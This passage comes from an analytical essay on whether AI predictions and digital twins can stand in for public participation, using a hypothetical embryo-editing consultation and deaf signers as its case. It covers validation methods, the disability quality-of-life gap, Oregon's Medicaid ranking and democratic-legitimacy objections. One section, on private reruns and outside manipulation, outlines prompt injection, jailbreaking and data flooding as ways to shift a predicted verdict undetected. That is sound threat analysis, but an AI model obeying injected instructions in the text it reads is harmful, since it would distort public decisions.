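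Some predictions reversed a real difference between groups or missed most of it. Catholics in the survey were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for ensuring an adequate income in retirement, but seven of eleven models predicted that atheists would be more likely to say this. White respondents were 20 points more likely than Black respondents to say that reducing inequality should not be a federal priority, but seven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other.

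A model can also predict a difference between groups that doesn't exist. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) changed one demographic field at a time and found that the models' answers shifted with every field, including where people's answers showed no such difference. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson argued in 2025 that a model told to speak as a member of a group may answer as outsiders imagine the group. They also found that models portray the members of a group as more alike than they are.

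A ministry could run the shuffling test before it trusted any prediction about deaf people. It would take hearing residents' past answers, add the label "deaf signer" and measure how much predicted approval of embryo editing changed. If the change was as large as the whole predicted gap between hearing and deaf residents, the model would be relying on a stereotype. The test can't show whether the stereotype is true, because that depends on what deaf signers think.

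### The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework

CIP's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* proposes a standard procedure for testing predictions about groups. CIP, the Collective Intelligence Project, is an organisation that works on public participation in AI, and it is piloting the framework with data from its Global Dialogues, in which thousands of people around the world discussed the future of AI. The test has three steps:

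1. Give a model a demographic profile, for example urban American women aged 18 to 25, together with that group's real answers to some earlier questions.
2. Ask it to predict what share of the group chose each answer to a question it has not seen.
3. Compare the predicted shares with the real ones.

CIP judges a model by its accuracy, its adaptability (whether new information about a group improves its predictions) and its representativeness (whether it performs equally well for every population). An overall score does not measure representativeness. Asking for the full range of answers is also sensible, since a model that could name only the majority view among deaf signers would get that view right but omit the two who approve.

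The framework tests predictions about groups, not individuals, so a model could pass without correctly predicting which deaf signers approve. It can also test only groups that the survey recorded and reached in reasonable numbers. The profile CIP describes covers region, age, religion and whether people live in a town or the countryside. To include deaf signers, surveyors would first have to ask people whether they sign and collect answers from enough who do.

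### Correcting predictions with a small human sample

Statisticians have a method for combining many predictions with a few real answers, called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form it is:

Corrected estimate = mean prediction for everyone + mean observed error in the sample

The observed error is a person's real answer minus the predicted one. Suppose the model gives each of the 20 deaf signers a 60% chance of approving. The ministry asks ten of them, chosen at random, and one approves. The mean observed error is 10% − 60% = −50 points, so the corrected estimate is 60% − 50 points = 10%, which is right.

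The ministry was a little lucky that its sample contained exactly one of the two approvers, which had about a 53% chance of happening. With neither or both in the sample, the corrected estimate would have been 0% or 20%, still much better than 60%.

But the model has contributed nothing. It made the same prediction for everyone in the group, so the 60% cancels out and leaves the sample's result. Predictions improve on that result only if they help identify which people differ from the rest. When predictions far outnumber real answers and the statistician gives them the best possible weight, a correlation of *r* reduces the required sample size by a fraction of about *r*². With the correlation of 0.2 that Peng and colleagues found, a survey of 400 people could shrink to about 385. Halving the sample would take a correlation of about 0.7.

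Steven Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, looked for such savings in two sets of behavioural experiments, one of which used the same panel as Peng and colleagues. The twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which individuals departed from them. Real answers reduced the error in the averages, but small samples of real answers often failed to make the estimates reliably more precise. Newer models and richer data about each person did not reliably change that.

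Each group also needs its own correction. In the example with both errors, predicted overall support was 3.6 points too high. If the ministry measured that error in a large survey and subtracted it from every prediction, the total it reports to the public would be exactly right at 48.8%. But predicted approval among the deaf signers would drop only from 60% to 56.4%, which is almost as wrong as before.

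Correcting the prediction for the deaf signers alone would not correct the predicted verdict either. Without their ten wrongly predicted approvals, predicted support would still be 51.4%, because of the three-point error for the general public. To measure approval in that group to within three points, the ministry would have to survey about 480 of the group's 880 members.

### Checking a group means asking the group

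All of these tests compare predictions with real answers. Checking whether a model is right about deaf signers therefore requires asking some deaf signers, which the prediction was meant to make unnecessary.

A few people are enough to expose a very bad prediction. If 12 of the 20 deaf signers really approved, the chance that five picked at random would all disapprove is less than 1 in 250, so five disapprovals would be strong evidence against the model. Showing that a prediction is accurate takes many more people. Even with ten answers, the ministry could not tell whether approval in the group was nearer 5% or 15%. In a country with tens of thousands of deaf signers, 400 answers would give a margin of error of about three points, but those answers would already be a good survey of the group.

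Elections reveal the total vote, but they can't replace a group-by-group check. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared predictions with the results of 14 races. The synthetic data typically missed the margin between the parties by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for averages of real polls. Because the ballot is secret, the results don't show how Black voters or deaf voters voted, so someone has to ask them.

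The best reply is that researchers could ask each group once, about many subjects, and then use the model for new questions. Wang, Shan and Ku similarly recommend auditing models on questions that people have already answered, to find out which conclusions about groups hold up. This would save a lot of surveying if accuracy on old questions carried over to new ones, but the evidence that it does is poor. THESEUS came within about two points of real polls on Trump's approval and on voting intentions for Congress, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Wang, Shan and Ku found that the same models were reliable about savings but unreliable about attitudes. Embryo editing is a new question about attitudes, so researchers can't assume that a model with a good record on party politics will be right about it.

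The people who answer must also resemble the people who don't. A correction has the same weakness as the Aarau simulations, whose "abstainers" had all voted. If the ten deaf signers who talk to the ministry trust officials more than the other ten do, their answers will correct the model for people like themselves. Wang, Hunt and colleagues note that, in general, applying one population's correction to another requires extra assumptions about how similar the two are.

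### Errors that better models could remove

Some of these faults, such as excessive rationality, a preference for respectable answers and too little variety, come from how companies build language models, so better models might not have them. Larger models do somewhat better. Wang, Shan and Ku tested five families of models in two sizes each, and the larger version reproduced between 6 and 18 points more of the real differences between groups.

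Progress has been uneven, though. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and several other models, and none did better overall than GPT-4.1. Verasight found that newer models, combinations of models and live news did not improve THESEUS, and that going from 500 simulated people to 5,000 reduced its error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Richer descriptions of simulated people can even do harm by pushing their answers in a progressive direction, according to DAPLab, a Columbia University laboratory that worked on the twins. Wang, Shan and Ku tested a group of systems that included the recent GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5. The best of them reproduced about 60% of the real differences, compared with 82% for the simple statistical model.

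That comparison also shows the value of new data, since the statistical model had access to other people's answers to the same questions and the language models did not. Without more information, even a perfect model can't distinguish between two people with identical records or detect that someone has changed her mind since she last answered, so correcting those errors requires asking people again.

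Researchers have nobody to ask about the views of future generations or the reflective verdict. But they could try to reach living people who ignore every survey by visiting them, paying them for their time or bringing an interpreter. If that worked, those people would no longer be missing, and researchers could check the model's predictions for them.

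## Predicting the verdicts of disabled people

Predicting disabled people's verdicts can look especially attractive because public processes exclude them in obvious ways. It is also especially risky, because doctors, parents, journalists and officials have written much of the text from which a model could learn about disabled people's lives.

### Barriers to taking part

A wheelchair user can't attend a hearing in a room reached only by stairs, and a blind resident can't comment on a document that her screen reader can't read. A deaf signer needs an interpreter, and someone with an intellectual disability may need a plain-language version of the proposal and more than three minutes to speak. Getting to the venue can also be difficult. According to *Impairment and Disability Identity and Perceptions of Trust, Respect, and Fairness*, American adults with disabilities are almost twice as likely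 as others to face transport barriers and to be unemployed or in the lowest income brackets.

Physical barriers are common even at polling places, which American law requires to be accessible. The US Government Accountability Office examined 178 of them during the 2016 election and found that 60% had at least one potential impediment, such as a steep ramp.

Some barriers are legal. A court can appoint a guardian to make decisions for an adult it considers incapable, and in some countries that adult also loses the vote. Germany barred people who had a guardian for all their affairs from voting in federal elections, a rule that excluded more than 80,000 people until the constitutional court struck it down in 2019. A model could include such people in a predicted verdict without any change in the law, so a government could say it had counted their views while still denying them the vote.

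### How outsiders rate disabled lives

Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people for *The Disability Paradox* (1999). Of those with serious and persistent disabilities, 54.3% described their quality of life as good or excellent, although outsiders would have expected most of them to be unhappy. People who rated their lives as poor often mentioned pain, fatigue and loss of control. *Disability, Quality of Life, and Vitalism in End-of-Life Care* notes that researchers have for decades studied the gap between disabled people's judgements and those of health professionals.

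Lisa Iezzoni and colleagues (2021) surveyed 714 American physicians and found that 82.4% thought people with significant disabilities had a worse quality of life than other people. Only 40.7% were very confident that they could give disabled patients equally good care. In *‘I Am Not The Doctor For You’*, Lagu, Haywood and colleagues (2022) analysed focus groups in which some physicians said they had tried to discharge disabled people from their practices.

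These figures do not prove that the physicians were wrong, because more than half of a group can have a good life while the group's average quality of life is still lower than other people's. A fairer test would be to ask people with and without experience of a condition to rate the same description of it, as Oregon happened to do in 1990.

### Oregon's ranking of medical treatments

In 1987 Oregon stopped paying for some transplants under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A seven-year-old boy, Coby Howard, died of leukaemia after raising $80,000 of the $100,000 he needed for a bone marrow transplant. The legislature then decided to extend Medicaid to almost everyone below the poverty line and limit the cost by covering fewer treatments. *The “Oregon Plan” and the ADA* (Roggin, 1994) describes how a commission of 11 people would rank treatments by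 importance, and legislators would decide how far down the list they could afford to go.

The law required the commission to seek the public's values. Early in 1990 a non-profit group organized 47 community meetings, where people discussed the cases of eight imaginary patients and sorted nine kinds of care by priority. Of the 1,048 people who came, two-thirds were college graduates and 69.2% worked in health or mental health care (Nagel, 1992, *Combining Deliberation and Fair Representation in Community Health Decisions*). Only 4.4% were on Medicaid, although people on Medicaid stood to lose treatments. Participants raised prevention and quality of life most often, and length of life was near the bottom of the list.

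The commission also paid for a telephone survey of 1,001 Oregonians, chosen by random dialling. Interviewers described 31 health situations and asked people to score each from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (good health). They also asked whether the person had ever experienced the problems. *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1992) compared the answers for Congress. The table shows how many points people took off for some of the problems.

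| Problem | Points off, people without experience | Points off, people with experience | Number with experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a walker or wheelchair under one's own control | 38.5 | 23.8 | 78 |
| Being in bed or in a wheelchair that someone else controls | 56.4 | 50.4 | 74 |
| Trouble learning, remembering or thinking clearly | 37.5 | 31.4 | 122 |
| Ear pain or trouble hearing | 22.2 | 20.4 | 315 |
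| Needing help to eat or go to the bathroom | 10.4 | 14.7 | 40 |

The two groups differed significantly on 12 problems, and each time the people with experience took the more favourable view. In the last row they took the less favourable view, but that difference could be due to chance. We can learn little about deafness from the ratings for hearing, because the question also covered earache and a telephone interview of 30 to 40 minutes would have been difficult for many deaf people.

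Everyone's answer counted equally, so the 78 people who had used a walker or wheelchair hardly affected the result. The overall average deduction was 37.3 points, close to the average of 38.5 among people who had never used one.

People who overstate how bad a disability is undervalue treatments that save disabled people's lives and overvalue treatments that prevent the disability. Suppose a treatment saves the life of someone who will use a wheelchair afterwards. Its benefit is 100 − 38.5 = 61.5 points by the ratings of people without experience of the disability, and 76.2 by the ratings of people with that experience. A treatment that prevents the need for a wheelchair is worth 38.5 points by the first group's ratings and only 23.8 by the second's. The public is likely to overvalue prevention in this way when it judges embryo editing.

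The commission made its first list with a formula that combined these scores with costs. The list ranked treatment for thumb-sucking above treatment for AIDS, and the commissioners withdrew it. For a second list, they sorted 709 pairs of conditions and treatments into 17 categories, ranked the categories, and used the survey only to help order the treatments within each category. They then moved 40% of the pairs at least 50 places by hand. The legislature agreed to pay for the first 587 pairs.

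Oregon needed federal permission, and on 3 August 1992 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) refused it under the Americans with Disabilities Act. HHS (1992) said the survey "quantifies stereotypic assumptions about persons with disabilities". It also objected that the commissioners had adjusted the list by "quality of life" and "ability to function", and said that doing so expressly valued people without disabilities more highly. Both values had come up at the community meetings.

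HHS and the Office of Technology Assessment disagreed about how much the survey had mattered. HHS cited Oregon's calculation that more than 120 services would move at least 30 places if a constant replaced every value from the survey. The Office of Technology Assessment found that the estimates of benefit had not been an important influence on the final order. It also recalculated the ranking using only the ratings of people who had experienced each problem, without the commissioners' manual adjustments. This moved 45 pairs by ten or more lines. Three pairs gained coverage and three lost it.

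The second calculation is the better measure of the harm from misjudgement, because it corrects the bias instead of removing the survey. The Oregon case is therefore strong evidence that other people's views can outweigh those of the people concerned in a survey of the whole public, but weaker evidence that this deprived them of much treatment. Using their views would usually have moved treatments for their conditions down the list, since they thought those conditions less bad than other people did.

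The poorest respondents also had the most trouble with the questions. Half of those at or below the poverty level gave some logically inconsistent answers, compared with 37% of people with higher incomes. One example of an inconsistent answer was rating a disability as worse than the same disability with another one added.

The Clinton administration later approved a revised plan on condition that Oregon change the ranking process further. The National Council on Disability, a federal agency, cited the 1992 refusal thirty years later in a letter about Oregon's programme (NCD 2022). According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Notice of Intent* (2026), the federal government has told the state that by 1 January 2027 it must stop using the list to define what Medicaid covers.

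### The British jury on embryo editing

A citizens' jury in September 2022 suggests that it would also be a mistake to infer that disabled people oppose embryo editing from the fact that outsiders underrate disabled lives. Over four days near Cambridge, 21 people with personal or family experience of genetic conditions discussed whether the British government should ever consider changing the law to allow embryo editing for serious genetic conditions. They voted 17 to 4 that it should in some circumstances, according to Wellcome Connecting Science's *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2022).

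The jurors attached 15 recommendations. They wanted editing to be available only where there was no alternative, only for conditions that met a clear framework, and through publicly funded health services. They wanted parents to be free to refuse it without disadvantage. They also proposed legal protection against discrimination for people whether or not their parents had used editing. Some of the minority could not support editing at present because they were concerned about the inequalities that disabled people already face.

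A model that predicted 81% approval would have matched the vote exactly but left out the conditions, which took up much of the jury's work and which a government would need to know before writing a law.

The 17 to 4 vote is also weaker support for editing than it appears. The jurors voted on whether the government should consider a change, and the organizers told them to assume that editing would be completely accurate. Yevgenievna, who feared that editing might cause cancer, could have voted yes on that assumption and still refused the real procedure.

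Only seven of the jurors had a genetic condition themselves; nine were parents of someone with a condition, and five were other close relatives. Given the vote total, anywhere from three to all seven of the jurors with a condition (43% to 100%) could have voted yes. The organizers point out that many conditions begin in childhood or limit people's ability to speak for themselves. This is a good reason to include relatives, but their views may still differ from those of the people with the conditions. The organizers' list of condition types does not include deafness, so the vote is little evidence of what deaf signers think.

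The jurors were volunteers, mostly recruited through patient organizations, and Wellcome Connecting Science's *Evaluation Report UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2023) stresses that they were not a random sample of the public. To make attending easier, the organizers covered travel and childcare, put fridges for medication in bedrooms and paid each juror £800. Even so, three people with sickle cell disease or beta thalassaemia, all Black British, had to withdraw because of illness.

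Surveys can reach many more people with genetic conditions, though without four days of discussion. For *Survey on the perception of germline genome editing among the general public* (2018), Uchiyama, Nagai and Muto questioned 1,044 Japanese patients who said their conditions were related to their genes, along with 10,881 other adults. Respondents generally accepted editing genes that cause disease, but many worried about the risks.

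### Who speaks for a deaf child

People disagree about whether deaf children should get cochlear implants, and also about who is entitled to answer that question. More than nine in ten deaf children in the United States have hearing parents. An implant helps most with spoken language if a child gets it in the first few years of life, and much of that benefit may be gone by the time the child is old enough to choose, so parents have to decide before then.

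In 1990, the US Food and Drug Administration approved cochlear implants for children aged two and over. The National Association of the Deaf, an American membership organization, condemned the decision the following year. Many of its supporters regard themselves as Deaf with a capital D, members of a community with its own language and culture. They argued that a deaf child was healthy and did not need surgery, and that hearing parents were making an irreversible choice about a life they did not understand. Many hearing parents replied that they were responsible for their children and wanted to share a language with them. Implant users also disagree. Some are grateful that their parents chose early, some stop using the device, and many use both speech and sign.

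Each of these groups knows something the others don't, but none can report the verdict that a particular baby will eventually reach. Deaf adults know what it is like to grow up deaf, though perhaps not with today's implants. Parents know the child, but most have never been deaf. Adults who received an implant as small children know how their own childhood went, but not how it would have gone without one.

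In 2000 the National Association of the Deaf adopted a new position. It accepted cochlear implants as one tool among several and recognized parents' right to make an informed choice, while urging families to use sign language as well. A model that predicted the association's views from its 1991 statement would by then have been badly out of date.

How a modeller defines the group can matter as much as the choice of texts. Suppose that 20 of the 880 members of the general public in the invented community are deaf people who use implants and do not sign, and that 14 of them approve of embryo editing. Then 16 of the 40 deaf adults, or 40%, would approve, compared with 10% of the signers. A health ministry could truthfully publish either figure as the view of deaf people.

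### Language models that speak for disabled people

Researchers have paid limited attention to how language models represent disability, according to *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026). The studies it reviews mostly found bias. Older models scored sentences that mentioned disability as more negative or toxic, and one tended to frame disability simply as a medical problem in the body. GPT-4 discriminated against disabled candidates when asked to suggest the best people for a job.

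This evidence suggests that a model that treats deafness only as a medical problem might overestimate approval of embryo editing among deaf signers, while one that relies on the writings of Deaf activists might underestimate it among implant users. The evidence does not measure how well a current model would predict a disabled person's verdict.

Some designers have chosen not to make a model speak as a disabled person. *NeuroDivSim* (2026) presents a tool for people who design interfaces for neurodivergent users, such as people with autism or dyslexia. Its language model writes an editable description of how someone might use an interface. Fixed rules then apply that description to a task, so designers can see how each assumption affects the result. The developers say that their simulation is not "surrogate participation". They also warn that people may mistake a simulation for lived experience,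 and that imitating a disability as an exercise can lower people's opinion of what disabled people can do.

Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI* allows a larger role for simulated participants, such as testing questions before an organizer puts them to real people. But it warns that simulated participants may reflect the average user and miss people whose unusual experiences are important for finding problems.

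### Article 12 and people who communicate little

All the deaf signers in the invented community could answer for themselves with an interpreter. The case for prediction is stronger for people who can't answer a policy question even with support. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) addresses a related problem. It gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others, which means that the law must recognize their decisions, and it requires governments to give them access to the support they need to make those decisions.

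In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention said that if support is not enough, and it is not practicable to determine someone's will and preferences after significant efforts, other people must act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences". This test replaces the older one of the person's best interests, so the committee wants the representative to act as a delegate rather than a trustee.

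If a care home wants to move a man who has a profound intellectual disability and uses no words, the committee's standard says his carers must first try to find out what he wants. They might take him to see the new home with someone he trusts and watch how he reacts. They may infer an answer only if this fails, and they must base it on what they know about him, such as whose company he seeks and what he pushes away. What most people with his diagnosis prefer would be poor evidence of his will.

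The committee's guidance is influential but does not bind governments as the convention itself does. Australia, for example, has declared that it understands the convention to allow other people to decide for someone as a last resort. The standard also concerns decisions about a person's own life, so it has to be extended to cover a verdict on public policy.

An AI system might meet the standard for the move. It could search years of care records and, if the man's family agreed, video of his daily life. It might find that he sleeps badly whenever one housemate is away, which no carer had spotted because the staff changed often. If the home would otherwise have ignored his wishes, this would be a gain. His carers could check the inference by having him spend time apart from the housemate and seeing how he reacted.

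The same records would be useless for predicting his verdict on embryo editing, because they contain nothing relevant to it. A model could still assign him the public's average, a 48.8% chance of approving, but adding him at that figure would leave the overall approval rate at 48.8%. The ministry could then claim to have included him, even though he had no influence on the result.

People have mistaken others' words for a disabled person's before. In facilitated communication, a helper supports the hand or arm of a person who can't speak while that person types. In the early 1990s, many families believed it had revealed fluent thoughts in people who had never been able to express them. Wheeler and colleagues (1993) tested 12 users by sometimes showing the user and the helper different pictures. The users never typed the name of a picture that only they had seen, but some typed the name of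 the helper's picture. The helpers had been producing the words without realizing it.

Researchers could test an AI interpreter in a similar way, by replacing the man's records with another resident's and checking whether the system's answer changed. If it gave the same account of his wishes either way, it would not be interpreting his will. A changed answer would show that the system used his records but not that it understood them, so his carers would still need to watch how he responded.

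The committee permits inference only after significant efforts to learn what someone wants. The strongest objection to prediction is that these efforts take time and money, so a care home might stop making them if it could get a cheap prediction instead, and a ministry might do the same with people who need only an interpreter or a ramp. To meet the committee's standard, whoever used the system would first have to record how they had tried to ask each person and why that had failed. They would also have to leave a person out of the predicted verdict if nothing known about that person was relevant to the question.

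## Who holds the power to decide when a prediction replaces a process

If a ministry had to record how it had tried to ask each disabled person, it would still write the record itself and decide who could read it. The relocation objection extends this worry to every part of a predicted verdict. It would apply even to a model that got all 1,000 verdicts in the invented community right, because it concerns control rather than accuracy. It has four premises:

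1. A predicted verdict depends on choices that somebody has to make.
2. Different choices can produce different verdicts from the same population.
3. The people whose verdicts the model predicts do not make those choices.
4. To include people in a decision is to give them some control over it.

If all four are true, prediction includes nobody new, and whoever makes the choices controls the decision.

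Somebody has to choose the question and the data, and those choices can determine the result. The same accurate models predicted 27.5% support for embryo editing with one jury and 90% with another. Whether the public is shut out of these choices depends on the design. The 23 people who worked with 412 Food Rescue built and judged their own models, and a town could hold a real vote on how much weight each group should have.

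The premise about control is the most debatable, because it rules out the idea that counting someone's interests is a way of including her. A useful test is whether the verdict would change if she changed her mind. At a hearing, an absent person's change of mind has no effect. A digital twin updated with Yevgenievna's new view of cochlear implants would change its answer, so her opinion would have some influence. A synthetic respondent built only from the label "deaf signer" would give the same answer whatever any particular signer thought.

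"Includes nobody new" is therefore too strong for a twin that researchers keep up to date, and about right for a synthetic respondent. But influencing a prediction doesn't give people control over the decision, just as supplying phone data for a traffic forecast gives drivers no say in where the city builds roads.

### Eight choices and who makes them

Suppose a health ministry hires a contractor to adapt a language model from an AI laboratory. The table shows how the three organizations would probably divide the choices, compared with a hearing that the ministry runs.

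| Choice | Public hearing | Predicted verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the question | Ministry, though speakers can reject it | Ministry |
| Whose verdicts count | Ministry invites, and people decide whether to come | Ministry |
| Which verdict to estimate | No equivalent | Ministry, on the contractor's advice |
| Data | Participants say what they like | Contractor, using people's past answers |
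| Model | Officials judge the room for themselves | Laboratory and contractor |
| Weights and aggregation rule | Chair allots speaking time | Contractor proposes, ministry approves |
| When to run it | Ministry announces a date | Ministry, as often as it likes |
| Whether to obey | Ministry, subject to the courts | Ministry, subject to the courts |

The ministry has power in both columns. Prediction gives new roles to the laboratory and the contractor, while the public loses the roles it had. A laboratory can affect the verdict without having heard of the community, for example by training a model that is more favourable to technology than people are. The law could assign the choices differently. A legislature could fix who has standing, a court could strike out a loaded question, and a citizens' panel could choose the weights.

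People use the relocation objection to make two claims. The weak claim is that somebody always sets the rules of a prediction. The strong claim is that fewer people set the rules for a prediction than for a public process, and that those people are less accountable to the public.

Predictions have agenda-setters, but this is no reason to prefer a hearing, because hearings have them too. Rymon (2025), in *Of the People, By the Algorithm*, describes an example from the French Yellow Vest protests of 2019, when the government and the protesters each ran an online consultation with the same company's technology. The government chose four themes for its consultation, used a restrictive questionnaire, allowed no debate and did not show which proposals were popular. The protesters' consultation had eight themes, asked people to explain their proposals and give sources, and let them argue, vote and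 see the rankings.

That reply does not weaken the strong claim, and the French case gives that claim some support. Protesters who disliked the government's rules could set up a rival consultation and invite everyone, but critics of a ministry's model would need the personal data it relies on or the money to collect their own.

### Speaking for people who may never find out

In her much-cited essay *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), the philosopher Linda Alcoff asked whether it is ever valid to speak for people less privileged than oneself. One of her opening examples is Anne Cameron, a white Canadian novelist who wrote in the first person as a Native woman. Native Canadian writers asked Cameron to "move over" because her books were disempowering for Native authors, and she agreed. Another example is President George H. W. Bush, who declared in 1989 that the Panamanian people had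 spoken against Manuel Noriega, and then planned an invasion. Panamanians had voted against Noriega's side, but nobody had asked them about an invasion.

Alcoff accepted that people can sometimes speak for others, but she wanted them to question their motives, consider how their own position changes the meaning of their words, stay accountable to the people they speak for, and look at the effects of what they say. A ministry could predict deaf signers' views correctly and still not be accountable to them if they had no way to object.

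The political theorist Michael Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, treats representation as a claim that somebody makes to an audience, whereas Pitkin had concentrated on what makes a person representative. When a contractor tells a health minister that a model stands for "what deaf signers think", the contractor is, in Saward's terms, the maker of the claim, the model is the subject, "what deaf signers think" is the object, and the minister is the audience. The 20 actual signers are the referent. The object is a depiction of them, and it can be wrong, as when a model predicts that 12 of the 20 approve of editing and only two do.

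Saward thinks people can always dispute, or "read back," a claim to represent them by asking, "who are you to tell me what I want?" But they can do this only if they know about the claim. A politician who claims to speak for a constituency usually says so to the voters, while a contractor who predicts the public's verdict may report only to the minister. Saward also warns that claims to represent can silence people, and that elites with privileged access to the technology for making such claims can use them as weapons.

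He adds that such claims can empower people by making them visible. If the ministry published its estimate that 60% of deaf signers approved, the 18 who disapprove would have a false statement to attack and a reason to organize. In *Making Representations*, he counts a claim as legitimate if an appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions. But a claim may persist even when the group openly rejects it. Townsend and Lupin describe cases in which outsiders keep treating someone as a group's spokesperson although both that person and the group deny it.

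### Losing the power to refuse

Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, reviewed 16 proposals to replace human participants with language models in research and AI development. The stated reasons included speed or scale in 14 proposals, lower costs in eight, more diverse data in eight, and protecting participants from harm in six. Agnew and colleagues argue that substitution conflicts with three values: representation, which means making people's interests present; inclusion, which means sharing power with them; and understanding, which researchers gain by imagining themselves in a participant's place.

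None of the proposals concerned public decisions, so the argument has to be adapted. The point about inclusion needs the least change. Participants can withhold data, opt out, complain, resist, and report wrongdoing to a regulator or a journalist. They lose these options when a model replaces them. If the 20 deaf signers boycotted the hearing because it had no interpreter, reporters could write about the empty seats. With a model, the ministry could predict all 20 verdicts and announce that it had counted every deaf signer.

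Agnew and colleagues explain understanding by imagining an alien who wanders into a laboratory and presses a button on a preference scale. The researcher has no reason to think the alien prefers anything. An official who heard Yevgenievna compare music with cancer could ask what level of risk she would accept. Her digital twin could answer the same question fluently, but the official could not tell whether the reason it gave was hers.

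Their objection about representation is easier to answer. They say the proposals include no way to correct a model when it stops reflecting the views of the people it represents. A ministry could correct it by consulting those people again, but that would require the public participation the ministry had hoped to avoid.

### Whether the losers would accept the verdict

Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, judge AI representatives by six democratic values. Three are valuable in themselves: equality, authorization of those in power, and participation. The other three are useful for their results: conciliation between opposed interests, changes of mind through contact with others, and collective intelligence. They concede that politicians often represent voters badly, that an AI might follow a person's preferences more faithfully, and that the experiment is worth running.

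They still oppose handing software the parts of democracy that are valuable in themselves. People can't develop civic virtue by delegating politics, and when a model extrapolates from an old survey, nobody gets the chance to reconsider after meeting someone who disagrees. They think unequal power and deep disagreement make this worse. People who stand to lose money or rights have more reason to attack the method than participants in a low-stakes experiment.

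Lazar and Manuali's argument is most practical on conciliation, which means giving the losers a reason to accept defeat. Majority voting does this because everyone understands the rule and the losers can see that they had fewer votes. Lazar and Manuali doubt that anyone could reasonably expect losers to accept the output of an opaque model. In the invented community, the organized supporters of editing would lose by a predicted 512 votes to 488, without anyone having voted.

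The objection is weaker against virtual democracy than against a language model that writes the verdict itself. With virtual democracy, the ministry could publish the aggregation rule and anyone could check the addition. The 1,000 predicted votes would still be opaque, but each person is well placed to judge the prediction of their own vote. Publishing the predictions would weaken the secrecy that a ballot gives voters, because a signer's employer or neighbours could see how she would probably vote.

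The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to a different shortcut, letting randomly selected citizens' panels make binding decisions. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017), she argued that this would make the political system as a whole less legitimate. A panel's members may change their minds after days of discussion, while everyone else has to defer to them blindly. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), she distinguished political, reflective and informational senses of blind deference.

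Lafont's objection applies most strongly to predictions of the reflective verdict. If a ministry announced that the community would support editing after proper deliberation, the community's 512 opponents would have to accept the conclusion of a discussion that never took place. A prediction of the current verdict requires less deference, because people can compare their own answer with the one the model gave for them. *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), a post on Equality by Lot, a blog about choosing decision-makers by lot, replies to Lafont that deference need not be blind if an elected chamber has to check the decision. A legislature could check a model's verdict in the same way.

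### Private reruns and outside manipulation

A ministry could secretly run a model ten times and publish the result it likes best, which it couldn't do with hearings. Suppose small differences in wording, timing and the software's random numbers make predicted support vary around the true 48.8%, with a standard deviation of one point. A single run then has about a 12% chance of showing a majority for editing. An official who made ten independent runs would have about a 70% chance of getting at least one.

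Outsiders would also have a reason to interfere. Lazar and Manuali mention prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that a model reads, such as a letter to a consultation, and jailbreaking, which uses specially written requests to get around a model's restrictions. Someone who knew which public comments would become training data could also flood the consultation with comments of that kind.

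An attacker could reverse the community's verdict by raising the model's predicted approval among the 880 members of the general public by 1.5 points, which would add 13 approvals. A survey of 400 people would probably miss a change this small. In a country of ten million with the same proportions, an honest campaign would have to win over more than 120,000 people to reverse the verdict, while an attacker would still need a shift of 1.5 points.

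Real consultations are also vulnerable to manipulation. Bots flooded the British consultation on vaping with responses, but officials could at least spot the flood. A slight shift inside a model that predicts the public's verdict would produce no such flood for officials to notice.

### Organizing, persuasion and protest

Excluded groups have often won by making a majority or its leaders reconsider. In March 1988 the trustees of Gallaudet University, which serves deaf students in Washington, chose a hearing president over two deaf finalists. Students shut down the campus, and within about a week the university had its first deaf president. A perfect prediction of American opinion a month earlier would probably have shown that hardly anyone had a view on the matter.

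Majorities can also change. In Gallup's polls, American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 70% in 2021, after decades in which gay people had come out, campaigned and gone to court. An accurate prediction of the public's current verdict would have been no in 1996, and it could have been yes in 2021 only because people had kept campaigning.

People could still campaign if a ministry relied on predictions, but their campaigning might achieve less. Deaf signers who persuaded 40 neighbours before a referendum would gain 40 votes. If the ministry instead used digital twins built from the previous year's survey, persuading those neighbours would not change the prediction until somebody surveyed them again.

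An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University goes further, arguing that people form many of their political preferences by organizing with others, so an AI would find no finished set of preferences to collect. One example is ISAIAH, a multi-faith organization in Minnesota whose members include Muslim centres, churches, childcare providers and white rural workers. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, progressive Christians in the group were furious, while the Muslim coalition, Black barbershops and part of the rural membership supported the ruling. The groups' leaders, who had met regularly for years, negotiated a way to stay together. The next year their wider coalition helped to pass a large package of social legislation, despite having only a one-vote majority in the state Senate. A model of members' opinions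 might have predicted the split over abortion, but the decision to stay together depended on the negotiation.

The essay's other example is a formula for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first but later had to share it with patients and donors' families. Together, they took a decade to reach a compromise most could accept.

These are successes, and the essay concedes that ISAIAH is not typical and that civic groups in Weimar Germany helped the Nazis to power. Organizing also fills the invented hearing with supporters of editing, so anyone who values organizing has to accept some of the inequality criticized in the exclusion argument. AI could make organizing cheaper for groups with little money. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) predicts that AI will make citizen-initiated referendums cheaper and more frequent, but warns that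 it may weaken deliberation and civil society in the process.

### Governments that ignore what they know

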